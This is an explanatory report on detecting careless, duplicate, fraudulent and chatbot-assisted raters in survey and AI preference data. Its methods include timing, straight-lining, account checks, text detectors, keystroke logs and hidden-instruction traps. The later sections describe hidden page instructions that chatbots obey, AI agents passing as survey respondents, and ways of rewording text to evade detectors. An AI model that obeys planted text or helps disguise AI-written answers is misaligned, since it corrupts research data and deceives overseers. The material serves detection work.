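Two common measures of straight-lining are the *longest run*, which is the largest number of identical answers in a row, and *within-person variance*, which is how far one person's answers spread around that person's own average. Someone who answers 4 nine times and then 3 has a longest run of nine and a variance of only 0.09. Someone who answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 down the page has a longest run of one and a variance of 2, so they pass both tests even though their answers form a diagonal line.

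In Leiner's experiments, the longest run of identical answers was barely better than chance at identifying careless people. It caught 48% of them in the stress questionnaire, where picking records at random would have caught 46%, and 40% in the other experiment, where chance was 31%. The spread of each person's answers caught more, 62% and 57%, but still far fewer than timing did.

Identical answers can also be honest. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, define *valid straight-lining* as giving identical answers while reading carefully and answering truthfully. A teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. In a large American health survey, 16.4% of respondents gave the same answer to all five statements about life satisfaction. Removing them all would have excluded many people who were consistently happy with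 their lives.

Better questions can increase straight-lining. In Reuning and Plutzer's model, each answer reflects a person's real attitude plus random error. If five questions measure the same attitude equally well, reducing the error makes the five answers more alike. Reuning and Plutzer's simulations showed that removing valid straight-liners can seriously bias a study's results.

Identical answers are much stronger evidence of carelessness when they contradict one another. One grid in Zhang and Conrad's survey included statements both for and against immigration, so almost nobody could sincerely agree with all of them. Of the people who read it at normal speed, 0.9% straight-lined, compared with 32.4% of speeders. Another grid asked whether a mother should work full-time, part-time or not at all at four stages of her child's life. Someone could easily favor part-time work at all four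 stages, and 26.9% of normal-speed readers gave four identical answers, compared with 49.6% of speeders.

A rater who scores 50 answers as "not harmful" may be right every time if the chatbot rarely produces harmful answers. Straight-lining filters are more useful when the project includes answers that clearly deserve different scores.

### Left and right in shuffled comparisons

Pairwise comparisons allow a cleaner test if software randomizes which answer appears on the left. Position is then unrelated to quality, so a rater who judges only the text should choose the left answer about half the time.

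Over 200 comparisons, an attentive rater should choose the left option about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. About 4% of attentive raters will choose it fewer than 86 or more than 114 times by chance. An attentive rater's longest run on one side will typically be about eight. Among 1,000 attentive raters, about 45 would have a run of 12 or more and about six a run of 15 or more, so a limit below 12 would wrongly flag many of them.

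The table shows what several kinds of rater would produce.

| Rater | Left choices in 200 | Typical longest run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Usually 86–114 | About 8 | Passes |
| Always clicks left | 200 | 200 | Fails both tests |
| Judges half the pairs, clicks left on the rest | About 150 | About 15 | Fails both tests |
| Clicks at random | Usually 86–114 | About 8 | Passes |
| Alternates left and right | 100 | 1 | Passes, unless very short runs also count as a failure |
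| Copies a chatbot that has no side preference | Usually 86–114 | About 8 | Passes |

Straight-lining tests detect habits, such as always clicking the nearest button, but can't show that a rater read the answers. A person who clicks at random passes exactly as often as an attentive rater, because shuffling the answers makes both raters' sequences of left and right choices look like coin tosses. Someone who tries to look random by constantly switching sides may be easier to catch, since fewer than one attentive rater in 1,000 would complete 200 comparisons without choosing the same side at least five times in a row.

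Without shuffling, an uneven split is hard to interpret. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, reports that option A won between 52.8% and 70.0% of comparisons, depending on the rater. In 200 shuffled comparisons, 70% would mean 140 choices of the same side, far outside the expected range. Without shuffling, the same figure could reflect good judgement if A was more often the better option. Use of the tie button also varied, from 0% to 25.7%, and raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A project that offers a tie button should count its use separately, since a rater who always presses it never chooses a side.

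### Filters in AI data

Few studies of AI data report the separate effect of a speeding or straight-lining filter, and evidence that such a filter improved agreement between raters is hard to find.

DICES comes closest to a direct example of these filters. In one part of the dataset, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of them (15%) for low-quality work, such as spending suspiciously little time or giving every conversation the same label. Half of the conversations already had an "unsafe" label, so giving them all the same label was hard to justify. In the other part, the researchers removed 13 of 173 raters. They report results for the remaining raters but do not compare agreement before and after the removals.

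The removals also changed the gender balance of the sample. The published counts imply that 14 of the 61 men were removed but only 5 of the 62 women. This matters if men and women judge safety differently, and in *Whose View of Safety?* women rated images as more harmful on average than men did.

Agreement with other raters would be an imperfect test of a straight-lining filter. Just over 60% of the judgements that Aroyo and colleagues kept were "safe", so a rater who marked everything safe would match about 60% of other people's judgements, more than a random clicker would.

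Some projects use timing only to decide whose work to inspect. *Whose View of Safety?* flagged raters who finished about 55 images in under 20 minutes, or less than about 22 seconds per image. Reviewers then looked for images judged in less than 10 to 15 seconds with occasional long pauses between them, and for formulaic answers across related questions. They also read the raters' comments, which could be a reason to keep a rater.

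*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset for predicting people's individual taste in images, excluded 16 of 145 raters for reasons that included near-constant scores and inconsistent repeat ratings. A separate time limit removed 3,254 single responses, about 3% of the original total. A rater's scores counted as near-constant if the share of their answers taken up by their most common score was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. A rule like this fails if bad raters are common, because they raise both the average and the standard deviation. If more than about 14% of raters gave the same score every time, the rule would flag none of them.

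*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. It does not give a separate number for timing.

Researchers sometimes keep a fast rater after further checks. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes seven people who each compared 60 pairs of stories, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. One was much faster than the others but was an English major and a professional reader. The researchers recalculated the results without each rater in turn, and leaving out the fast one made no unusual difference.

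The rater's background is a good reason for keeping the data, but recalculating the result without the rater shows little about whether the rater was paying attention. Suppose six people prefer one model's stories 60% of the time and a seventh clicks at random. Removing the seventh raises the overall figure from 58.6% to 60%, a change small enough to easily pass as normal.

### Why a time floor misses chatbot users

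A time floor may miss raters who use a chatbot, because they may keep the page open longer than honest raters do. They may read both answers, struggle to choose, paste them into a chatbot, wait for its verdict and read the explanation before clicking. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found a longer median time for suspected chatbot users than for other people, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in longer submissions.

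A rater who pastes the whole comparison into a chatbot without reading it could have a verdict within 40 seconds, well below the 165-second floor. But that rater can avoid a flag by waiting another three minutes, perhaps while doing a second paid task. The floor can also miss slow software, such as the AI agent that evaded Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests and took much longer than people did.

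An upper time limit would catch some of these cases, but it would also catch raters who take a break or think hard about a difficult pair. *Just Be Human* removed far more people for being slow than for being fast, but slowness alone can't show which of them had used a chatbot.

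## Duplicate accounts and duplicate answers

Speeding and straight-lining filters examine one rater at a time, but finding duplicates requires comparing raters with each other. A project may be looking for one person using several accounts, or for answers copied from one account to another. Either can occur without the other, since a person with five accounts may judge every comparison afresh in each, and two friends with one account each may share their answers.

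Duplicate accounts make a dataset look larger than it is. Suppose 500 accounts answer the same question, and one person controls 40 of them and gives the same answer from each. The result is then only about as precise as one from 121 independent people, or 500² / (460 + 40²), because that person's answer is counted 40 times.

Majority votes are harder to distort, at least in a large pool. If a project picks three accounts at random for each comparison, someone who holds two of the accounts in a pool of ten will have both picked for about one comparison in 15, and can outvote the third rater there. In a pool of 500, this happens about once in 42,000 comparisons.

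### Checking accounts

Platforms and researchers can compare several kinds of account data:

| Check | What it uses | What it misses | Whom it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The number that identifies an internet connection | One person using home broadband and a phone | A household, office or student residence |
| IP range | All but the last part of that number | Accounts on unrelated networks | Strangers with the same internet provider |
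| Device fingerprint | Browser version, screen size, fonts and other details that together may single out a computer | One person with two devices | Siblings who share a computer |
| Location | The place estimated from the IP address | People who use a VPN | Honest people who use a VPN or are travelling |
| Identity | Identity document, tax number, phone number | An account that its owner has sold or rented out | People whose documents are out of date |

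IP addresses were never intended to identify individuals, as Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2018) point out in *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, but large clusters can still be informative. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their Mechanical Turk participants, and none of their Prolific participants, had IP addresses in closely related ranges.

A cluster of responses from one location is stronger evidence of duplicate accounts when the responses also share another odd feature. Ryan (2018), in *Data contamination on MTurk*, describes a survey in which one location in Buffalo, New York, appeared 68 times. The repeated location alone could be innocent, since software often gives many customers of one internet provider the same estimated location. But 68% of the respondents Ryan flagged there had typed 30 as their age into an empty box.

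Dennis and Pearson noticed that some responses came through internet providers with names like "Joe's Data Center" instead of familiar ones like Verizon, according to University of Kentucky's *MTurk research UK's Gatton College faculty making waves*. These companies turned out to be server farms, which rent out computers that people control remotely. Responses sent through them were significantly worse than the rest.

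Location checks can also find people who pass every other screen. *Changes in substance use, recovery, and quality of life* describes a Mechanical Turk study open only to US residents. The researchers first applied strict attention and comprehension checks, then looked up the locations of the remaining participants' connections. About 19% of these participants were probably outside the country, and excluding them left a final sample of 79.

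Location checks also flag some honest people. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) notes that some Americans hide their location for privacy or answer while abroad. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that a fraud-detection service flagged the IP addresses of 30% of one pollster's 2020 respondents, even though he had used trap questions. He could not tell how many of the 30% were frauds without knowing how often the service flags honest people.

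### Who was behind the bad survey data

*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026, *Perspectives on Psychological Science*) reports four studies spanning five years, which traced most of the data quality problems on Mechanical Turk, Lucid and other platforms to fraudulent users outside the United States. Magazines had blamed bots when data quality on Mechanical Turk fell suddenly in 2018, according to CloudResearch's *Data quality online research insider view*.

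The Association for Psychological Science describes how researchers showed pictures to Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor data and asked them to name the objects, some of which have different names in American and Indian English. Of these workers, 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. They also answered yes more often than no, as someone might who wanted to qualify for more surveys. The workers guessed a lower height for Mount Everest when the researchers mentioned a low number first, which is a well-known human bias.

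The team then invited participants to video interviews if their answers looked automated. The people they interviewed were real, and many spoke little English. The team also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale.

The picture test is the best of this evidence, because a simple script that clicks at random could not name a vegetable. The interviews show that people can produce answers that look like a bot's, but not how many bots there were, because only people would have agreed to be interviewed. Both the test and the interviews date from between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents could fill in surveys well. Leib Litman, one of the researchers, co-founded CloudResearch, a company that sells access to screened participants.

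A false location matters more for some rating tasks than others. A chemist in Nairobi can check a chemistry answer as well as a chemist in Toronto can. But if a project compares preferences across countries, a rater who claims the wrong country corrupts the comparison even if their answers are honest and careful.

In another case, the survey companies themselves supplied the false respondents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, the American firms Op4G and Slice billed clients more than $10 million between 2014 and early 2025 for work that contained fabricated data. Conspirators paid recruits a small fee to pose as ordinary survey takers, and some conspirators took large numbers of surveys themselves. In the later years, false data brought in about 90% of the firms' revenue. Three men had pleaded guilty by March 2026.

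Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* reports that the firms often mixed real responses with false ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". David Victorson, a psychologist who had bought a survey on mindfulness from Op4G, asked the FBI how much of his data was false and learned that nobody could tell. He collected all of it again, and his main findings held, although the numbers changed slightly. Other researchers lost confidence in their conclusions and had a 2023 paper on young adults with cancer retracted.

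An Op4G executive, rather than a customer's data check, exposed the fraud. AI developers that buy ratings are in much the same position as Op4G's clients if the vendor recruits the raters, checks the accounts and reports only the results. A developer could ask for the underlying account data, or at least have someone independent check a random sample of it.

### Accounts for sale

An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it now. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook groups where people trade accounts on Prolific and on AI-training platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier. Outlier asks new workers for an identity document, tax details and a verified phone number. It also pays different rates in different countries, so an account from a rich country is worth money to someone in a poor one. Some owners sell their accounts, and others let someone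 else do the work and split the pay.

The reporters tried to buy an account. They paid $70, then $30 for an extra the seller said they needed, and gave up when he asked for another $50. Some of these advertisements are therefore scams, so counting advertisements would overstate how many working accounts are sold.

They also posed as an account owner looking for a worker and offered 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One said a Canadian owner was already paying him 50%, and another sent pictures of projects he had done on an Italian account. A third said he managed a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, Outlier's later checks caught many accounts that had passed its identity check.

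AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up do the work themselves. The company did not answer directly, but said it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, and deactivates suspicious accounts as necessary.

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. Neither investigation shows what share of preference data comes from traded accounts.

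Several people can also share one account. AlgorithmWatch notes that family members in online gig work sometimes take turns. If a shared account gets the same comparison twice, different people may answer each time, and the account can look careless even though each person is consistent. Checking identity again during the project would catch more of these cases than a single check at the start.

NORC, an American survey organisation, recommends avoiding the problem by recruiting people from verified home addresses, as it does for its own panels. Its *Fraud problem reshaping survey research* calls this method "inoculated against fraud". That claim is too strong, because a verified address makes it hard to invent people, but the person who lives there can still hand the work to someone else.

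### The percent-match test

Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, designed the best-known test for copied answers to catch cheating by interviewers and survey firms rather than by raters. Some reach their target by copying real interviews and changing a few answers. Straight-lining filters miss these copies because the original answers came from a real person.

Kuriakose and Robbins's test calculates each respondent's *maximum percent match*, the largest share of questions on which that person gave the same answers as any one other respondent. If Anna matches Ben on 75% of questions and Carla on 25%, Anna's figure is 75%. Kuriakose and Robbins treated figures above 85% as suspicious, and concluded that a survey probably contained falsified data if more than 5% of its respondents were above that threshold.

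They chose 85% partly because of a simulation of 100,000 surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, apparently with both answers equally likely. The maximum match averaged 66% and never exceeded 85%. In two long-running American surveys, fewer than 0.05% of respondents exceeded 85%. *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) reports that when they applied the test to 1,008 national surveys with more than 1.2 million observations, about one survey in five failed.

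Some of those surveys came from the Pew Research Center. In its detailed reply, *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) objected that people's opinions are not as random as coin tosses. If two people have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, they will agree on all 100 less than 1% of the time, but on at least 85 more than 99% of the time.

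Simmons and colleagues repeated the simulation but let some questions have a more popular answer than others. In a typical simulated survey, 15% of respondents now exceeded the cut-off with 60 questions, and 91% did with 20. They also tested four of Pew's American telephone surveys, in which supervisors had monitored the interviewers, and found that between 12% and 39% of respondents exceeded the cut-off. In a survey about religion, 39% of Mormons closely matched another Mormon, but only 1% of Jews closely matched another Jew.

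Robbins answered the critics in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), maintaining that it is suspicious when many respondents match on nearly every question. Pew's results show that a single cut-off can't separate copied interviews from shared opinions, because the normal level of agreement depends on the questions and on who answers them. The results don't prove that the surveys he flagged were sound.

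Preference data are especially prone to false matches, since most comparisons offer only two options and many have a clear answer. Suppose two careful raters work independently and each picks the clear answer 95% of the time. They match whenever both pick it or both miss it:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Two careful raters should therefore match on about 90.5% of comparisons. If they judge 100 of the same pairs, they have about a 95% chance of matching on more than 85, so the test would flag almost every careful rater.

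Harder comparisons help less than one might expect, because the test uses each rater's closest match in the whole group. Suppose 100 honest raters judge the same 100 pairs, all equally hard, and any two raters agree 73% of the time on average. About 9% of the raters, more than the 5% limit, would still give the same answer as some other rater on more than 85 pairs.

Many raters also have few comparisons in common. If two honest raters agree 73% of the time and share only ten comparisons, they have about a 20% chance of matching on nine or ten.

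Shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying. Two independent raters who each miss 5% of clear comparisons will both miss the same one only about once in 400. Over 200 clear comparisons, only about one such pair in 6,000 would share five or more mistakes by chance. This calculation assumes that no comparison misleads many careful people. Raters who consult the same chatbot can also share its mistakes without any contact with each other.

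### Similar written reasons

Some projects ask raters to explain their choices, which gives them text to compare. The simplest measure of overlap, *Jaccard similarity*, is the number of different words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. Take these two invented reasons:

- "The first answer is clearer and gives sources."
- "The first answer is clearer and cites studies."

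They share six words out of ten, so their similarity is 0.6. A third rater might write, "Response one explains things better and backs up its claims." That means much the same as the first reason but shares only the word "and" with it, so their similarity is 0.06.

An *embedding model* can recognise such paraphrases because it turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Researchers usually compare two lists by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

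Xu and Malkin used both measures on answers about how drone operators should handle people's data. They compared participants they suspected of using a chatbot with everyone else:

| Average similarity within the group | Suspected chatbot users | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Meaning (cosine) | 0.535 | 0.347 |

The suspected chatbot answers were much more alike in meaning than the other answers but shared only slightly more words. They were also longer, with a median of 31 words against 12, which may explain some of the difference. Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used a chatbot, so some answers are probably in the wrong group.

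These results suggest that word overlap is the better test for copying between accounts. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a second account and changes a few words might leave an overlap of 0.8, far above the average for chatbot answers. A cut-off based on meaning would catch more reworded copies, but it would also link strangers who had asked the same chatbot and honest raters who had noticed the same flaw. Neither measure works on very short reasons, because dozens of people may independently write "more accurate".

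Before chatbots, two long and nearly identical explanations usually meant that one person had written both or that someone had copied. Now they may also come from two people who pasted the same question into the same chatbot. A rare misspelling in both texts suggests that one person wrote them, especially if the accounts also share a device. If dozens of accounts with nothing else in common give smooth, similar explanations, a shared chatbot is more likely.

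The two cases also need different remedies. If one person is behind three accounts, the project can keep the answers from one account and still have a human judgement. But if three people copied their verdicts from a chatbot, keeping one person's answers leaves the chatbot's verdict in the data.

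## AI-text detectors, typing records and hidden instructions

Comparing raters with one another can reveal that many of them use the same chatbot, but it can't identify a lone rater who uses one. To find that rater, projects check the wording of written answers and records of how the rater typed them. They can also put a hidden instruction on the page, which a language model will read but a person normally won't. These screens work best when raters have to write something, such as a reason for their choice.

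### What a text detector learns

An AI-text detector scores a passage and labels it AI-written if the score is above a threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is, because chatbots tend to pick likelier words than people do. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, GPTZero measures both predictability and how much it varies within a passage. Pangram and Originality.ai are *classifiers*. Their developers train a model on human and AI passages to find whatever differences best separate the two groups.

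Short answers are hard to classify because each word carries only a little evidence. Suppose a detector scores each word, and the average score is 0.2 standard deviations higher in AI text than in human text. If the word scores are independent, the average scores of n-word AI and human passages differ by 0.2√n standard deviations of the passage average. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human passages, the detector would catch about 98% of 500-word AI passages, 30% of 80-word passages, and 5% of 12-word passages. The best commercial detectors do much better than this on short text, but they also make more mistakes as passages get shorter.

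### Error rates in recent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI passages of similar length and content. The passages included news stories, blog posts, reviews and extracts from novels. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote the AI passages.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged, best thresholds | AI text missed, best thresholds | Human text wrongly flagged, threshold of 0.5 | AI text missed, threshold of 0.5 |
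|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The "best thresholds" columns are optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each kind of text using the same passages they then tested. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. A project that uses one threshold for everything should expect results closer to those in the last two columns. Pangram and GPTZero still did well there, but Originality.ai missed 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4.

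About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words, which is closer to the length of what raters write. Based on the published rates for each kind of text, Pangram missed about 2% of the short AI passages and wrongly flagged about 1% of the short human ones. GPTZero missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 2%. Originality.ai returned an error for some of these passages, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

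People can also disguise AI text with tools such as StealthGPT, which rewrites it to evade detectors. When Jabarian and Imas put the AI passages through StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories.

Epoch AI tried to evade detectors without a special tool. It gave three newer models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece of about 500 words in the same style. The June 2026 version of Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, while GPTZero and Originality.ai versions from the same month missed 11% and 18%. All three detectors caught almost everything the models wrote from only a basic prompt. A rater who has already written dozens of explanations could easily give a chatbot five of them to imitate.

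Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. With a sample of that size, either detector's false-positive rate could still be about 0.6%, which would mean 60 wrong flags for every 10,000 honest explanations. Originality.ai flagged 19 of the passages, 16 of them fiction.

Survey answers are often less polished than the text in these tests. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared real answers from three surveys conducted before 2020 with AI answers to the same questions. It measured the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI response a higher score than a randomly chosen human one; random guessing would give 0.5. When a model wrote answers from the questions alone, this probability was between 0.81 and 0.93 for the best detector on each survey. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.74 when a model polished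 a real person's answers. When an AI agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, no detector exceeded 0.68. The study tested mainly free research methods and did not include the three commercial detectors above, which might have done better.

Even a better AI-text detector can't show whether a rater made the choice herself. It may flag the explanation of a rater who made her own choice and used a chatbot only to correct her grammar, even though her judgement is human. It may also miss a rater who copied a chatbot's choice but wrote his own explanation.

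### Detectors for a single task

A detector trained for one task can be much more accurate than a general one because it only has to separate people's answers from chatbots' answers to the same questions. Veselovsky and colleagues found this with their 2023 classifier for medical summaries. But training such a detector requires human answers written before ChatGPT or under supervision, which a new project rarely has.

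Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, tried a method that needs only AI answers. They had chatbots answer each survey question 20 times, then used an embedding model to measure how similar each participant's answer was to the closest chatbot answer. They applied the method to three surveys from 2021, whose participants could not have used ChatGPT, and three from 2023 and 2024.

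| Similarity needed for a flag | Answers flagged, 2021 surveys | Answers flagged, 2023–24 surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 2.1% |

At 0.7, the method flagged more answers written before ChatGPT's release than after it, probably because people answering the same question often make the same points. At 0.9, it wrongly flagged almost nobody but may have missed most AI answers.

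Asking a chatbot whether an answer looks AI-written worked badly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each flagged more than 40% of the answers from 2021. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged only 6% of the 2021 answers and 31% of the later ones. But the surveys also differed in subject and in where the researchers found participants, so AI use may not explain the whole increase. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

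Wang and colleagues instead looked at everything each respondent had written. Their AI agents left fewer optional questions blank than people did, stayed closer to the questions, and wrote answers more similar in length. In one survey, the agents answered ten written questions and people answered two. With only five known human respondents for comparison, a score based on these habits caught 27.7% of agents and wrongly flagged 5% of people. The best text detectors caught 12.0% at the same false-positive rate. If one respondent in 100 were an agent, only about 5% of the respondents flagged by this score would be agents.

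This approach might suit rating projects, because a rater may explain dozens of choices. However, requiring at least 20 words per explanation would make honest raters' answers more similar in length, which would remove one of the clearest signs of AI-written text.

### Non-native writers and human reviewers

In 2023, researchers found that AI detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English students, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which makes their wording more predictable. OpenAI cited possible harm to these students as one reason for not releasing its own detector.

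The low error rates in newer tests do not show this problem has gone away. Epoch AI's human authors were well-known writers, and Jabarian and Imas sorted their passages by genre, not by the writer's first language. Rating projects often employ people around the world and ask them to write in English, as the Community Alignment project did in Brazil and Italy. Such a project could supervise some non-native raters as they write and count how many of their answers a detector flags.

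People can learn to recognise AI text too. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. Jabarian and Imas, who cite this work, point out that expert readers can't check text on a large scale. Less specialised readers make more mistakes. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, a 2024 study, people were 76% accurate at identifying who had written questionnaire answers. The researchers called the automatic detectors of the time "completely unusable".

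Detector scores can also conflict with human reviewers' judgments. In one survey from *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), reviewers flagged nine of 128 responses as suspicious. A detector rated 12 as 100% AI-written, but the reviewers had judged nine of those 12 legitimate, and nobody knew for certain which judgments were correct. In another survey, the detector could not process 47 apparently genuine responses because they were too short.

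OpenAI's contractors have to judge one another's work without detectors, Cox reported. A company can test how accurate such reviewers are by planting errors. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, did this at the language-learning company Duolingo by adding fake "copy-typing" alerts to real exam sessions without telling the reviewers. A data vendor could add similar alerts to explanations that it knows honest raters wrote.

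### From keystrokes to a flag

A script on a web page can log each key press, paste and switch to another window. The project then compares this log with the final text. If a rater submits 60 words after 12 key presses, most of the text must have come from somewhere else. It could have come from a chatbot, but also from a word processor, dictation software or a translation tool.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or made far too few keystrokes for the length of their answer, then checked by hand whether the person could have typed it. About 9% submitted answers consistent with help from AI or another outside source, even though the studies tried to deter it.

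The flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a screen for poor performance would tend to keep them. If all of them had scored that much higher, they would have raised the whole group's average by about 0.14 standard deviations. But their questionnaire answers were less consistent, and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which could mean that one person was answering as several participants.

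Xu and Malkin used a stricter paste rule, because 31% of their participants had copied or pasted something at least once. They ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 people in the summer of 2025, and treated participants as suspected chatbot users if they did any of the following:

- copied at least ten words from the survey and also pasted at least ten words from elsewhere
- pasted text at least as many times as there were written questions
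- pasted text containing a phrase from a chatbot's own web page, such as "Ask ChatGPT"
- said at the end that they had used AI

These rules flagged 8% of participants in the standard survey on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, they flagged 2% in a version twice as long and none in a version that asked people not to use AI. Each group had about 50 people, so the differences between the Prolific versions could easily be due to chance.

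Only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension check correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The researchers suggest that some people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the rest without reading. A rater can therefore be both AI-assisted and disengaged. Suspected users took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .118).

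But these comparisons don't separate chatbot use from differences between platforms. The published percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related IP addresses, so the lower comprehension scores could reflect that platform's pool of workers as much as AI use.

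Neither study had *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of who had used a chatbot. Their rates of 8% and 9% are rates of suspicious typing. Like any paste count, they can include people who pasted in their own drafts and miss people who retyped a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin had tried to get ground truth in a pilot study by randomly assigning 88 students to use a chatbot or not, but found that the students behaved too differently from online participants. For example, the students did not browse other websites during the survey.

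Switching windows is weaker evidence than pasting. A rule based on frequent switches agreed with Xu and Malkin's main rules for 79.9% of participants, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. The switching rule would probably do even worse in preference data, because careful raters leave the page to check facts. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns researchers not to use Prolific's check for AI help when a task requires outside research, since copying and switching windows are then part of the work.

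That check combines more than 15 kinds of behaviour. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* (2026) reports a precision of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Both figures can be true only if at least about 31% of the test answers came from AI. If only 1% of a project's answers came from AI, the precision would be no higher than 63%, even if the check caught every one of them.

Typing records have done better at detecting AI agents, where researchers can be sure which responses come from people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues checked for typing that was too fast or too even, too few key presses, and unusual patterns of pasting. These checks flagged every commercial agent working without human help and none of the 211 in-person participants. When a person assisted an agent called Atlas, the detection rate fell to 63%. The researchers warn that the checks may also miss people who use a chatbot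 only to improve their own answers.

### What happens when pasting is disabled

Xu and Malkin also ran their survey with copying and pasting disabled for 51 people on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of these people still used a chatbot. Their main rules for detecting chatbot use depended on pasting, so they had to judge these answers differently, and the rate is not directly comparable with the 83.7%.

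The answers did not improve. In this group, 29.4% of respondents gave poor ones, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Keystroke data was entirely missing for 13.7%, probably because they had switched off or altered the survey's script. In one 72-word answer, the respondent chose the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace as a dinner guest and promised "brilliant insights and poetic curiosity".

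Xu and Malkin therefore recommend leaving paste enabled and recording its use. Blocking paste stops some people from pasting a chatbot's answer, but it also removes the most useful evidence about everyone else. Blocking may work better on Prolific, where Veselovsky and colleagues found that combining it with a ban on AI reduced AI use. A rating project could allow pasting in most tasks, block it in a small random sample, and compare the explanations from the two groups.

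### Hidden instructions

A hidden instruction is text in a page that a person normally can't see, such as white words on a white background. If a rater copies the whole page into a chatbot, the chatbot also receives the hidden text and may follow it, for instance by using an unusual word in its answer.

Rilla and colleagues ran a study on Prolific in which one question came with a hidden instruction to include the word "hazelnut" in the answer. Sixteen participants (1.6%) used the word. Only two of them scored poorly on a standard bot-detection test, so the hidden instruction flagged people whom that test would have passed.

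The largest reported use of this method was in peer review. The machine-learning conference ICML assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a policy that banned AI, which they had all agreed to. For each paper, the organisers chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file to include both in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

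The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all the conference's reviews. They checked each one by hand, deleted it, and rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who broke the rule. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time. The method works only if the reviewer gives the file to a chatbot and copies the phrases into the review, so this figure is not the share of AI use it caught. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless cases. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period.

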